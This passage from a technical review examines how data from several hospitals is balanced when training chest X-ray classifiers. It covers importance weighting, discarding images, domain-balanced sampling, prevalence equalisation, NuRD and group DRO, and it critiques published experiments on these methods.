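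Weights may have less effect in practice than the formula suggests. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that weights on the loss changed a network's decisions early in training, but that the effect later faded. Discarding images had a lasting effect. The effect of weights may fade because a large network can eventually fit nearly every training image, so all the losses are close to zero and multiplying them by different weights makes little difference.

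*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found a similar contrast on several datasets, including a set of celebrity photos in which networks identify blond hair and few of the men are blond. Making the network larger increased the worst-group error when the researchers weighted the images, but decreased it when they discarded some.

Repeating rare images has its own risk. When LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes by upsampling or by weighting the loss, worst-group accuracy on two benchmarks collapsed during long training. They suspect that the networks overfitted the few images given the most weight. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports the same collapse when researchers balance combinations of class and shortcut. In the effusion example, the 6,000 PadChest positives would be most at risk of being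 overfitted, since each counts nearly seven times as much as a CheXpert positive.

Stopping training early seems to prevent most of the damage. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on separate validation images, sampling by weight did about as well as discarding images (78.4% against 78.8%). Chest X-ray researchers commonly stop early too, so weights might work well enough for them. Compton and colleagues tested only discarding images, so their experiments don't show whether weights would work as well.

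### Balancing many findings at once

The effusion example has a single label, but most chest X-ray classifiers predict several findings from the same image. Discarding an image because it shows no effusion also discards its labels for the other findings. *mldr.resampling* (2023), which describes software for data with several labels per example, identifies this as a basic difficulty of resampling. If effusion and cardiomegaly occurred independently in PadChest, balancing effusion would reduce the number of PadChest images with cardiomegaly from 9,150 to about 1,360. But the two often occur together, so more of these images would be kept, and the prevalence of cardiomegaly in PadChest would rise. *Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets* (2020) states more generally that resampling one class inevitably changes the numbers of the classes that occur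 with it.

Balancing different findings can also require opposite cuts. Effusion is more common in CheXpert, so balancing it means discarding PadChest images. Pneumonia is twice as common in PadChest, so balancing it means discarding about half of CheXpert's negatives. No single undersampled dataset meets both requirements. Compton and colleagues avoided the conflict by training a separate network for each label. This makes balancing simpler, but it multiplies the work and loses any benefit a network might get from learning several findings together.

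In principle, a developer could balance every combination of findings across the hospitals. Fourteen findings allow 16,384 (2^14) combinations, of which *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet* (2025) counted 836 in the NIH images. Just over half of the images had no finding, and another 8.5% had only infiltration, a loose term for a hazy area in the lung. Nearly all the other combinations were rare, and many would have no match at a second hospital, so their weights would be enormous or undefined.

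A more practical approach uses the fact that the training loss is a sum with one term per finding. A developer can compute a separate set of weights for each finding and apply it only to that finding's term:

w_c(y_c, d) = P(y_c) / P(y_c | d)

For 14 findings and two hospitals, this takes 56 weights. A PadChest image with an effusion but no pneumonia would count 4.76 times in the effusion term and about once in the pneumonia term. Sampling can't weight findings separately like this, because drawing an image brings in all its labels. The weights make each finding equally common at both hospitals within its own term, but combinations of findings can still differ. For example, pneumonia might be more common among images with an effusion at one hospital than at the other, in which case identifying the hospital would help the network predict pneumonia.

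Balancing other patient characteristics as well increases the number of groups. In one experiment, *MIMM-X* (2025) linked the effusion label in CheXpert to both sex and age. Rebalancing was one of only two methods that generalised well there, but it required knowing each patient's sex and age group. With two hospitals, two sexes and two age groups, and each finding either present or absent, there would be 16 groups per finding, and the rarest might contain only a handful of images.

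## The 2021 experiment on domain-balanced sampling

Tetteh and colleagues trained networks on pairs of hospitals, using either random batching or domain-balanced sampling. They tested each network on images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. The average AUC was 0.82 with random batching and 0.86 with domain-balanced sampling. Both methods used equal amounts of data from each hospital, so the researchers attributed the gain to the mix of images within each batch. That explanation is doubtful because the two procedures may have differed in other ways that affect accuracy.

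### Set-up

The experiment used all four public datasets and four findings: cardiomegaly, effusion, edema and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). Tetteh and colleagues chose these findings because every dataset labels them. They left out pneumonia, although every dataset labels it too. In the experiments of Compton and colleagues, adding a second hospital often caused large losses for pneumonia.

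The researchers took 27,520 training images from each dataset. This limit was probably due to the size of CheXpert, which had 29,420 images in the form they used, while MIMIC-CXR had 96,155. In each run, they trained on 55,040 images from two hospitals, used 11,008 from a third to decide when to stop training, and used 13,760 from the fourth for the final test.

The researchers started with a DenseNet-121 with ImageNet weights. To save time, they shrank the images to 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the usual number of pixels. During training, they randomly rotated, shifted and rescaled the images, a common way to make a training set more varied. They trained the network for up to 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the best AUC at the validation hospital.

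For random batching, the researchers merged the two training datasets and used batches of 64 images, as Cohen and colleagues had done in earlier work on pooled X-rays. For domain-balanced sampling, they kept the datasets separate, drew images from each at every step, computed one loss per dataset and updated the network using the sum of the losses.

### Results

The table gives the average AUC over the four findings at the validation hospital and at the test hospital.

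| Training hospitals | Validation hospital | Random | Balanced | Test hospital | Random | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.91 | PadChest | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| NIH, PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | 0.84 | 0.89 | CheXpert | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | 0.89 | 0.91 | NIH | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| NIH, MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.89 | PadChest | 0.87 | 0.91 |
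| CheXpert, PadChest | NIH | 0.79 | 0.81 | MIMIC-CXR | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| MIMIC-CXR, PadChest | CheXpert | 0.88 | 0.89 | NIH | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Mean | | 0.84 | 0.88 | | 0.82 | 0.86 |

In the figures Tetteh and colleagues report, domain-balanced sampling did better than random batching in five of the six settings and tied in the other, although they write that it did better in all six. The gains in AUC ranged from 0.01 to 0.06, averaging 0.04 for edema and consolidation and 0.03 for cardiomegaly and effusion. Random batching did better in only one of the 24 comparisons for individual findings, with an AUC of 0.92 against 0.90 for cardiomegaly on PadChest.

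The tie may well be a mistake. For the networks trained on CheXpert and PadChest, the two methods have the same AUC on MIMIC-CXR for every finding: 0.88 for cardiomegaly, 0.93 for effusion, 0.90 for edema and 0.86 for consolidation. In the other five settings, the methods match to two decimals in only one of 20 comparisons. The validation AUCs for this pair of hospitals differ (0.79 and 0.81), so these should be two different networks. Perhaps someone entered one set of results twice or tested the same saved network twice. The experiment would then contain only five real comparisons, and the average gain would still be about 0.04.

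Four datasets give six possible training pairs, and the two remaining hospitals can be assigned to validation and testing in two ways, making twelve arrangements. The table covers six of them, but the validation scores partly make up for the missing ones, because the validation hospital also supplied no training images. Domain-balanced sampling had the higher validation AUC in all six. These scores are too optimistic for both methods because the researchers chose the stopping point that maximised them, but there is no obvious reason why this would favour either method.

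### Number of training runs

Tetteh and colleagues write that they used three random seeds and averaged the results, but their results table lists only one seed for each setting, and a different one each time (0, 42, 99, 1, 2 and 3). Each AUC may therefore come from a single training run.

The published means have margins of ±0.07 for random batching and ±0.05 for domain-balanced sampling. These match the standard deviation across the six settings, so they mostly reflect how much harder some test hospitals are than others. They don't show how much an AUC would change if the researchers trained the same network again.

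*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* gives a rough idea of that variation. Its researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and repeated the procedure five times, including the search for good training settings. For ordinary training on eight findings, the AUC on PadChest had a standard deviation of 0.007 or 0.014, depending on how they chose the final network. If the standard deviation for single runs is 0.014, it is about 0.02 for the difference between two runs. A gain of 0.01 could then easily be due to chance, but a gain of 0.06 would be hard to explain by chance. The runs of Tetteh and colleagues may have varied more, because their training sets were much smaller.

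Domain-balanced sampling came out ahead in all five settings, with no ties. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen only once in 32 times, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But any other difference between the two procedures that was present in every run would produce equally consistent results.

### Noise from the mix of hospitals

Tetteh and colleagues argue that random sampling can bias the network because a batch may contain too few images from one hospital, or none. But when the hospitals' training sets are the same size, random and balanced sampling minimise the same average loss. Shuffled batches of 64 then contain about 32 images from each hospital and almost never come from only one.

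Domain-balanced sampling could still help by removing the variation around 32, but this is probably a small part of the noise in training. At each step, the network changes each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, averaged over the batch. For a given weight, let σ² be the variance of the gradient among images from the same hospital, and let δ be the difference between the two hospitals' average gradients. The variance of the batch average is then

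random batching: (σ² + δ²/4) / 64

domain-balanced sampling, 32 images per hospital: σ² / 64

If δ is half of σ, domain-balanced sampling lowers the variance by 6%. Random batching would achieve the same reduction with 68 images per batch instead of 64. For domain-balanced sampling to halve the variance, the hospitals' average gradients would have to differ by two standard deviations. It's hard to see how removing so little noise could raise the AUC by 0.04.

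### Batch size and shuffling

A larger batch could have a much bigger effect. Tetteh and colleagues give a batch size of 64 for all runs, but they don't specify whether domain-balanced sampling took 32 or 64 images from each hospital. The size of the training sets fits both readings, since 27,520 images make exactly 860 batches of 32 or 430 batches of 64.

If each hospital supplied 64 images, the domain-balanced networks learned from 128 images per step and the others from 64. In the example above, the variance would fall by 53% instead of 6%, and nearly all of the reduction would come from the larger batch. The network would also take 430 steps per epoch instead of 860.

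Whether this would raise the AUC depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Tetteh and colleagues kept it at 0.001 throughout training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used a default of 0.00005, one twentieth of that, to adapt another ImageNet network, ResNet-50. The comparison is rough because the right rate differs between networks. But when steps are large and the rate never falls, noisy gradients can keep a network from settling on a good solution, and a larger batch reduces that noise. Tetteh and colleagues report no runs with other learning rates or batch sizes.

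The order of the images is also uncertain. Tetteh and colleagues write that they sampled the training data "sequentially" from the original datasets. This may only mean that they took the first 27,520 images in each file list. But if they also fed the images to the network in that order, random batching would not have mixed the two hospitals' images. In every epoch, the network would have trained on 430 batches from one hospital and then 430 from the other.

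Training in such long blocks could hurt performance, because the network can lose some of what it learned from the first hospital while it learns from the second. Each check at the validation hospital would also come just after 430 steps on one source. If the long blocks did hurt performance, the experiment would show only that mixing two hospitals is better than alternating between them in long blocks, and ordinary shuffling would fix the problem just as well.

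Tetteh and colleagues call the earlier method "random batch sampling" and describe it as uniform sampling from a merged dataset, which suggests that they shuffled the merged data. But their concern about batches from a single hospital makes sense only if they did not. Their released code should show the order of the data and the batch size. A new run with shuffled data and equal batch sizes would then show how much of the gain remains. No replication of the experiment appears to have been published.

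### Separate losses

Keeping the datasets apart may also change how the network processes each image. If Tetteh and colleagues passed each hospital's images through the network separately, batch normalisation (the rescaling of internal signals by batch averages) used only that hospital's averages. This would partly cancel differences in brightness and contrast between the hospitals, whereas a mixed batch would preserve them. The separate losses are consistent with separate passes, but the researchers could also have computed them after a single pass through a mixed batch.

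Such rescaling can help or hurt. After training, the network rescales images with running averages collected from both hospitals, so it may process an image differently than it did in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that batch normalisation interfered with methods for domain generalisation because different batches came from different sources, so they froze it. Teterwak and colleagues tried unfreezing it, since the extra noise can prevent overfitting. If the gain in the X-ray experiment came from rescaling each hospital's images separately, equal numbers of images from each hospital would not be essential.

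Tetteh and colleagues also give no formula for their weighted loss, which they say deals with imbalance within each finding. If the weights made rare positive images count more, and the researchers computed them separately for each hospital under domain-balanced sampling but once for the merged data under random batching, the domain-balanced runs would have equalised the weighted prevalence between hospitals as well. Recognising the hospital would then not have helped predict the label in those runs. Weights that only made some findings count more than others would not have had this effect.

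Adding the two losses instead of averaging them probably made little difference. With the simplest form of gradient descent, doubling the loss doubles every step. But Tetteh and colleagues used Adam, a training method that adjusts each weight by approximately

step = learning rate × m / √v

where m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. Doubling the loss doubles m and multiplies v by four, so √v also doubles and the step stays the same. For example, if the gradient of some weight is steady at 0.02, then m and √v are both 0.02 and the step is 0.001. With a doubled loss both are 0.04, and the step is still 0.001.

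Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, makes the cancellation inexact. To apply it, the usual software for Adam adds a small multiple of each weight to that weight's gradient before the division. This addition stays the same when the loss doubles, so its strength relative to the rest of the gradient halves. Tetteh and colleagues set the multiple to 0.00001, so the effect should be small.

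### The TorchXRayVision network

Tetteh and colleagues also compared their networks with an existing DenseNet-121 from TorchXRayVision, a software library of chest X-ray datasets and trained classifiers that two of the researchers, Cohen and Viviano, helped to create. The DenseNet-121 had been trained on eight datasets to detect 18 findings. Its mean AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for the domain-balanced networks. The team presents its result as almost as good despite much less training data.

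The two figures measure different things. The network's eight training sources included all four hospitals in the experiment. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that its training data overlap with the test data, so it may have learned from some of the test images. Its score therefore does not show how well a large pooled network works at a new hospital. The score also does not isolate the effect of sampling, because the networks differed in their training data and in the number of findings they learned.

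The comparison helps explain the low scores at NIH. Even the TorchXRayVision network, which had trained on NIH images, averaged only 0.82 there, compared with 0.91 on PadChest. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the NIH images or their labels rather than from the move to a new hospital. For edema, the TorchXRayVision network's AUC at NIH was 0.76, lower than the 0.79 of the domain-balanced networks that had not trained on any NIH images.

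The TorchXRayVision AUCs on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which come from different hospitals, are also identical to two decimals for all four findings (0.90, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90). This could be chance, but together with the tie described above it suggests that the table contains copying errors.

### Domain-balanced batches in benchmark ERM

Research on domain generalisation commonly starts with equal batches from each domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, the field's main testbed, to compare training methods on seven image datasets. At each training step, every method receives one batch from each training domain. This includes empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which they describe as minimising the sum of errors across domains and examples. Tetteh and colleagues proposed a very similar procedure a year later.

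Teterwak and colleagues follow DomainBed's procedure, and in their code each training domain adds 32 images to every step. On DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles, training on five styles therefore uses 160 images per step. Switching from merged data to this arrangement without adjusting the batch size also multiplies the images per step by five.

For chest X-rays, it is less clear whether ERM drew equal batches from each dataset. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* describes ERM as minimising the loss over pooled data, which suggests random batching. But the experiments used a modified version of DomainBed, so ERM may well have drawn equal batches here too. Either way, the proportions would have been similar, because the training data contained 249,995 images from MIMIC-CXR and 191,229 from CheXpert, a split of 57% to 43%.

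In benchmarks that build ERM batches this way, comparing ERM with a more complex method shows what the method adds to domain balancing, but not whether domain balancing itself improves on random batching. Tetteh and colleagues tested this directly, so their experiment is useful despite its gaps. A stronger test would run ERM with both random and domain-balanced batches in a framework such as DomainBed, using the same number of images per step and several seeds.

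### No measure of shortcut reliance

Tetteh and colleagues suggest that a domain-balanced network is less biased towards either training hospital, or not biased at all, but their only evidence is its higher AUC at other hospitals. They did not measure whether their networks relied on hospital identity. They also report no results on unseen images from the training hospitals, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between internal and external accuracy shrank.

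Such a test would have required little extra work. The researchers could have used unseen images from both training hospitals to compare patients who had a finding at the hospital where it was rare with patients who did not have it at the hospital where it was common. If domain-balanced sampling had made the classifier rely less on which hospital an image came from, the AUC for these pairs should have risen more than the AUC for pairs from the same hospital.

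There is little reason to expect the sampling itself to cause such a reduction, because it leaves the prevalence at each hospital unchanged. The per-hospital loss weights or separate batch normalisation could have changed the network's reliance, but the published results cannot show whether they did.

Experiments by Compton and colleagues may offer indirect evidence. They found that adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings. They based their training code on that of *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. If they kept DomainBed's equal batches, accuracy fell in those settings even with domain-balanced sampling.

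## Equalising disease prevalence across hospitals: results and limits

If a disease is equally common at every training hospital, the hospital alone no longer predicts the label. Compton and colleagues tested whether balancing prevalence in this way makes networks more accurate on the four public datasets. It usually did, but a network trained on one hospital's images was sometimes even more accurate. In theory, a network may also keep using hospital identity to make predictions after balancing.

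### Balanced pairs of hospitals

Compton and colleagues first compared training on one hospital with training on two, in 108 settings. They then equalised prevalence within each pair of hospitals by discarding images, usually negative ones, from the hospital where the disease was rarer. They discarded images only from the larger class because earlier theoretical work had found this was the best strategy for the worst case. The test images still came from both hospitals.

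| Effect of adding a second hospital without balancing | Settings | Balanced pair beat unbalanced pair | Balanced pair beat single hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy fell | 47 | 45 | 33 |
| Worst-group accuracy rose | 61 | 35 | about 54 |

Where the second hospital had done harm, balancing nearly always repaired some of it. But in 14 of those 47 settings, the developer would still have done better to leave the second hospital out. Where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of 61 settings, probably because it discards images. In about seven of them the balanced network did worse than the single-hospital one, judging by the shares reported for each added dataset:

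| Added dataset | Worse than single hospital, unbalanced | Worse than single hospital, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 33% | 11% |

Averaged over the four datasets, adding a second hospital's data hurt performance in 43% of settings without balancing and about 19% with it. Balancing helped least when the added dataset was CheXpert. In 20 of the 27 settings that added CheXpert, the label is more common there than at the starting hospital, so balancing discards some of the starting hospital's images, all of which the single-hospital network had trained on.

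To see how much the lost images mattered, Compton and colleagues repeated the comparison with both pools cut to the size of the starting hospital's dataset. Balancing a pair of hospitals now gave lower worst-group accuracy than leaving the pair unbalanced in 16% of settings, compared with 27% before. The loss of data therefore explains a good part of the failures, but not all of them.

The 108 settings contain only 54 different comparisons between a balanced and an unbalanced pair, each counted twice, because the order of the two hospitals changes neither the training set nor the test images. For example, pooling NIH and PadChest images gives the same training set whichever hospital comes first.

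Balancing helped most when the two prevalences were far apart, whichever hospital had more disease. A linear formula based on the finding and the ratio of the prevalences predicted the actual changes with a correlation of 0.74. This correlation overstates the formula's accuracy if the researchers fitted and checked it on the same results. With nine labels, the formula has 18 adjustable numbers, and fitting that many to 54 random results would give a correlation of almost 0.6. One would still expect balancing to help more when the gap in prevalence is larger, because hospital identity is then a more useful shortcut.

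It is less clear that the balanced networks relied less on the hospital. Discarding negatives also raises the overall prevalence of the disease, from 28.5% to 40.3% for effusion in CheXpert and PadChest. As with class balancing, this rise alone can improve worst-group accuracy even if the networks still use the shortcut. The side effect grows with the gap in prevalence between the hospitals, so the correlation can't separate the two explanations. Accuracy on the images that a hospital-only rule classifies correctly and on those it misclassifies would help, but Compton and colleagues report this only for unbalanced training.

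The experiment also does not measure accuracy at a new hospital, because both test hospitals had supplied training images. The best evidence on that question is still the equal-prevalence cohort of Zech and colleagues. Of the five cohorts, it had the highest AUC at Indiana, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely.

### Label and hospital can stay linked within the image

Balancing makes the label independent of the hospital across the training set as a whole. But Puli and colleagues, whose reversed pneumonia test was described earlier, point out that the label can still depend on the hospital among images that look alike.

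In an invented example, hospitals A and B each contribute 200 X-rays, and half of the patients at each have pneumonia. Pneumonia adds one unit of brightness to the lungs. Hospital A's image processing adds another unit to every image. Each image also has a side marker, whose style matches the image's hospital 80% of the time.

| Group | Brightness | Images with A-style marker | Images with B-style marker |
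|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, pneumonia | 2 | 80 | 20 |
| Hospital A, healthy | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| Hospital B, pneumonia | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Hospital B, healthy | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The marker alone does not help predict pneumonia, since 100 of the 200 patients with an A-style marker have it. But among images with a brightness of 1, which could come from a healthy patient at A or a sick one at B, the probability of pneumonia is 20% with an A-style marker and 80% with a B-style marker. A network that minimises its loss on this balanced dataset will therefore use the marker.

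The network's accuracy is 90%, because it correctly classifies every image with a brightness of 0 or 2 and 80% of the others. If pneumonia later affects 90% of patients at A and 10% at B, accuracy rises to 98%. If those percentages are swapped, it falls to 82%. The network's accuracy still depends on how the disease is distributed between the hospitals, which balancing should have prevented.

The network could perform much worse at a third hospital whose processing brightens images as A's does but whose markers look like B's. Every healthy patient's image there would have a brightness of 1 and a B-style marker, and the network would give each of these patients an 80% probability of pneumonia.

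Puli and colleagues give a more extreme example in which the features are normally distributed. When the link between the label and the unwanted feature is strong enough, the best predictor for balanced data does worse than one that ignores the input.

The problem would disappear at hospitals A and B if the marker were always correct, because the network could subtract A's extra brightness exactly and classify every patient correctly at any prevalence. A network can identify the dataset from a whole chest X-ray almost perfectly, so this failure is probably mild at the training hospitals.

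Even a perfect marker would not help at the third hospital, though, because the network has learned no correction for it.

Compton and colleagues suggest that this theory explains their results for atelectasis, the label for which balancing most often failed. Embeddings from the atelectasis networks identified the hospital with 93% accuracy, compared with about 99% for other labels. This is thin evidence, and atelectasis prevalence also differs less between the datasets (from 5.5% to 20.1%) than the prevalence of most other labels, so balancing had less to correct.

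### Removing the remaining dependence

Puli and colleagues propose a remedy called Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD). They use "nuisance" for a feature whose link with the label may change, such as the hospital. The method looks for a summary of the image, r(x), such that once r(x) is known, the nuisance z adds nothing to the prediction of the label. In the invented example, the network would have to stop using brightness and find some other sign of pneumonia that looks the same at both hospitals, because the marker alone is no help.

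NuRD has two steps:

1. Break the overall link between label and nuisance, either by weighting the images or by training an image generator and producing new images in which the two are independent.
2. Train a network on the result to minimise

prediction loss + λ · I([y, r(x)]; z)

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when the nuisance gives no information about the label and the summary together. A separate network estimates it during training. λ sets the strength of the penalty and was 1 in the experiments.

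For chest X-rays, the researchers used the outer four pixels on each side of the 32 by 32 image as the nuisance, so the method did not require hospital labels. They tested it on the mixture of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images described earlier, in which pneumonia was strongly linked to the hospital.

| Training method | Accuracy, link as in training | Accuracy, link reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 89% | 37% |
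| NuRD with generated images | 70% | 41% |
| NuRD with weights | 75% | 61% |

With weights, NuRD cut the gap between the two tests from 52 percentage points to 14. The network relied less on the hospital but still used it to some extent, and its 61% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Generated images worked badly, perhaps because they were not realistic enough for the network to learn from.

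Cropping off the border did not help. A network trained by ERM on the cropped images scored 39% on the reversed test, so the centre of the image must also contain traces of which hospital it came from. NuRD can correct for some of those traces because they tend to vary with the border.

The experiment compares NuRD only with ERM, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from the penalty. The result is evidence that the classifier relied less on hospital-specific features, but because both hospitals supplied training images, it doesn't show that accuracy would improve at a new hospital.

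### When a balanced dataset is enough

Schrouff and colleagues ask more generally when training on balanced data gives a robust model. By robust they mean that its average loss stays the same however strongly the label and the nuisance are linked, and that no other model would do better. They divide the image into a part related only to the label, a part related only to the nuisance and a part related to both. Two conditions on the balanced data are together sufficient:

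- The label-only part contains everything in the image that helps predict the label.
- Among patients with the same label, the label-only part does not depend on the nuisance.

Causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, help to check these conditions. Suppose referral patterns influence both who has pneumonia and which hospital they attend:

pneumonia ← referral → hospital

pneumonia → lung shadow

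hospital → marker

Balancing works here because the shadow contains all the useful information and looks the same at both hospitals in patients with the same diagnosis. Schrouff and colleagues tested this structure on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell small digits from large ones, and the nuisance was a band of red or blue noise. On test images without a link between digit and colour, balancing raised accuracy from 72% to 88% and worst-group accuracy from 38% to 84%. The researchers could no longer read the colour from the network's embeddings.

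Now add one feature that depends on both:

pneumonia → brightness ← hospital

This breaks the first condition, because brightness adds information about pneumonia beyond what the shadow provides. In the matching digit experiment, the colour of the noise depended on both the label and the nuisance. Despite balanced training, accuracy was only 67% and worst-group accuracy was zero.

Real chest X-rays probably fall between these graphs. Contrast processing changes how fluid looks, so the appearance of fluid is a mixed feature of the kind that causes problems. The second condition fails if patients with the same label are sicker at one hospital, because their lungs will then look different.

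The direction of the arrows in the causal graph is also in some doubt, because most labels in the public datasets come from reports that radiologists wrote after viewing the image. The lung shadow therefore arguably causes the label. In such a graph, Schrouff and colleagues find that balancing can still make the loss stable but may reduce accuracy, because choosing examples by label and nuisance creates a new link between the nuisance and the useful part of the input. They showed this on product reviews, where balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9% to 40% but left overall accuracy at only 58%.

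The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dataset that violates them may still benefit from balancing. They also apply to the best possible predictor, which a network trained on limited data may not match.

### Balancing compared with more complex methods

These limits matter less if the alternatives are no better. Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing with two methods designed to raise worst-group accuracy. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) keeps increasing the weight of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Just Train Twice, which needs no group labels during training, trains one network briefly, then trains another with the examples the first misclassified repeated many times.

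Just Train Twice averaged 74.1% over the four benchmarks, less than the 76.2% from balancing the classes. Group DRO did better, but its advantage came almost entirely from one benchmark. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with balancing applied to every combination of class and shortcut.

| Training method | Celebrity photos | Birds | Online comments | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
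| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 61.3 | 67.6 |
| Balancing by discarding | 85.6 | 89.1 | 71.8 | 68.9 |
| Balancing by weighted sampling | 84.3 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 69.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 69.9 | 78.0 |

In the sentence-pair task, a network must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is a negation word such as "never". Only 7% of the examples contain a negation word. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves about 9,100 of 206,000 examples, which is a lot of data to lose to remove a shortcut that rarely applies. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better because it can penalise a mild shortcut without discarding so many examples.

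A similar trade-off could explain why balancing reduced performance in many of the settings where adding a hospital had improved it. If a network was hardly using the hospital an image came from to predict disease, equalising prevalence would have removed training images for little benefit.

Discarding is also fast, with a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO, and it adds no settings to tune. But the results of all the methods depended heavily on how the researchers chose the final network. Choosing it by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy reduced performance by 10 percentage points with discarding and 17 with weighted sampling. Compton and colleagues chose their networks by an F1 score that weights both classes equally but ignores the hospital. They acknowledge that selecting by worst-group accuracy might have improved their two-hospital results.

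Idrissi and colleagues always started from the full mixture of groups, so a hospital cannot use their benchmark results to judge whether a developer should have pooled the data at all.

### Why weights can stop working

Weighting avoids losing images, but its effect can fade in networks large enough to fit all their training data. Idrissi and colleagues explain this with a result about logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, long training without restraint leads to the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples on either side.

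Suppose a measurement is 0 and 2 for two healthy patients and 6 and 9 for two sick ones. The widest-margin boundary is at 4, halfway between 2 and 6. Giving the healthy patients ten times the weight changes the course of training, but the boundary still ends up at 4. Discarding the healthy patient at 2 moves it to 3, because the boundary depends only on the nearest patient in each group, and reweighting doesn't change which patients those are.

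*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason why removing data may help. It proves that cutting groups to equal size can lower the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when extreme values are fairly common. A large group is more likely to contain extreme examples, which push the decision boundary towards the small group. If most healthy images come from one hospital, a few extreme ones could push the boundary into the region of another hospital's sick patients.

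The argument about weights is exact only for linear classifiers, but Idrissi and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep networks. When they removed early stopping and kept weight decay low, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 percentage points with weighted sampling and by only 1.5 with discarding data.

Stopping early also makes weighted sampling behave more like discarding common examples. The sampler draws rare examples repeatedly, so it takes longer to get through the common ones. On the celebrity photos, the best weighted network had seen only about 44% of the common examples when training stopped. A developer who uses weights to avoid discarding images may therefore train on fewer of them than expected.

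### Recent tests with sex and chest drains

Two studies from 2026 balance chest X-rays by label and a shortcut, but neither uses the hospital as the shortcut. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, linked effusion to the patient's sex in CheXpert, and sex alone predicted the label correctly in 95% of their training images. They balanced the data by repeating images with rare combinations of sex and label, so each of these appeared about 19 times as often as an image with a common combination.

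They also tried adding a penalty, based on distance correlation, that pushes the features used for effusion to be independent of those used for sex. The last column of the table shows how often a simple classifier could identify a patient's sex from the effusion features, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training method | Effusion AUC, standard test | Effusion AUC, link reversed | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
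| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Balancing and penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |

Balancing removed most of the reliance on sex and improved the standard result, even though it repeated many images. The penalty made sex much harder to predict from the features but barely changed the AUC, so much of the information about sex that remained after balancing apparently did not affect the diagnosis. The link between sex and diagnosis was far stronger than most differences between hospitals, so balancing could help more here than it usually would.

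In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) instead equalise prevalence after training. They study pneumothorax detection, where the shortcut is the chest drain. If most patients with drains in the training data have a pneumothorax, the network learns a higher starting probability for anyone with a drain. They correct this by recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. For a well-calibrated score, this amounts to replacing each group's prevalence term in the log-odds with a common one.

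A DenseNet-121 was tested on pairs in which the drain was a misleading cue, each made up of a patient with a pneumothorax but no drain and a patient with a drain but no pneumothorax. Recalibration raised the AUC on these pairs from 0.23 to 0.73. On pairs in which the drain was a correct cue, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. The network had evidently learned to recognise pneumothorax itself, but before recalibration the drain had outweighed that evidence in its predictions.

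Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data worked less well, with AUCs of 0.45 and 0.81 on the two kinds of pairs. The test set had only 100 images, so all of these figures are imprecise. Recalibration also overcorrected a foundation model called MedImageInsight, whose AUC became higher when the drain was misleading (0.90) than when it was helpful (0.73).

Applied to hospitals, this method would discard no images and require no retraining, and a developer always knows which training hospital an image came from. The method is harder to apply to a new hospital, because the correction depends on how the network scores that hospital's patients, and estimating it requires labelled images from there.

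## Other training methods that use several hospitals' data

Balancing uses hospital labels only to decide how often an image appears in training or how much weight it gets. Other methods build the labels into the training objective, usually to make the network behave similarly across the training hospitals. On chest X-rays, none of the best-known methods has consistently beaten ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) at a new hospital.

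### Four objectives

As before, R_d is a network's average loss on the images from hospital d.

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst hospital, max_d R_d, instead of the average. During training, each hospital has a weight q_d. Every step multiplies q_d by exp(ηR_d), where η is a small constant, rescales the weights to add up to one, and updates the network to lower Σ_d q_d R_d. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of one model with an error of 0.3 in every domain and another with no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 0.25, while group DRO selects the first because its worst error is lower.

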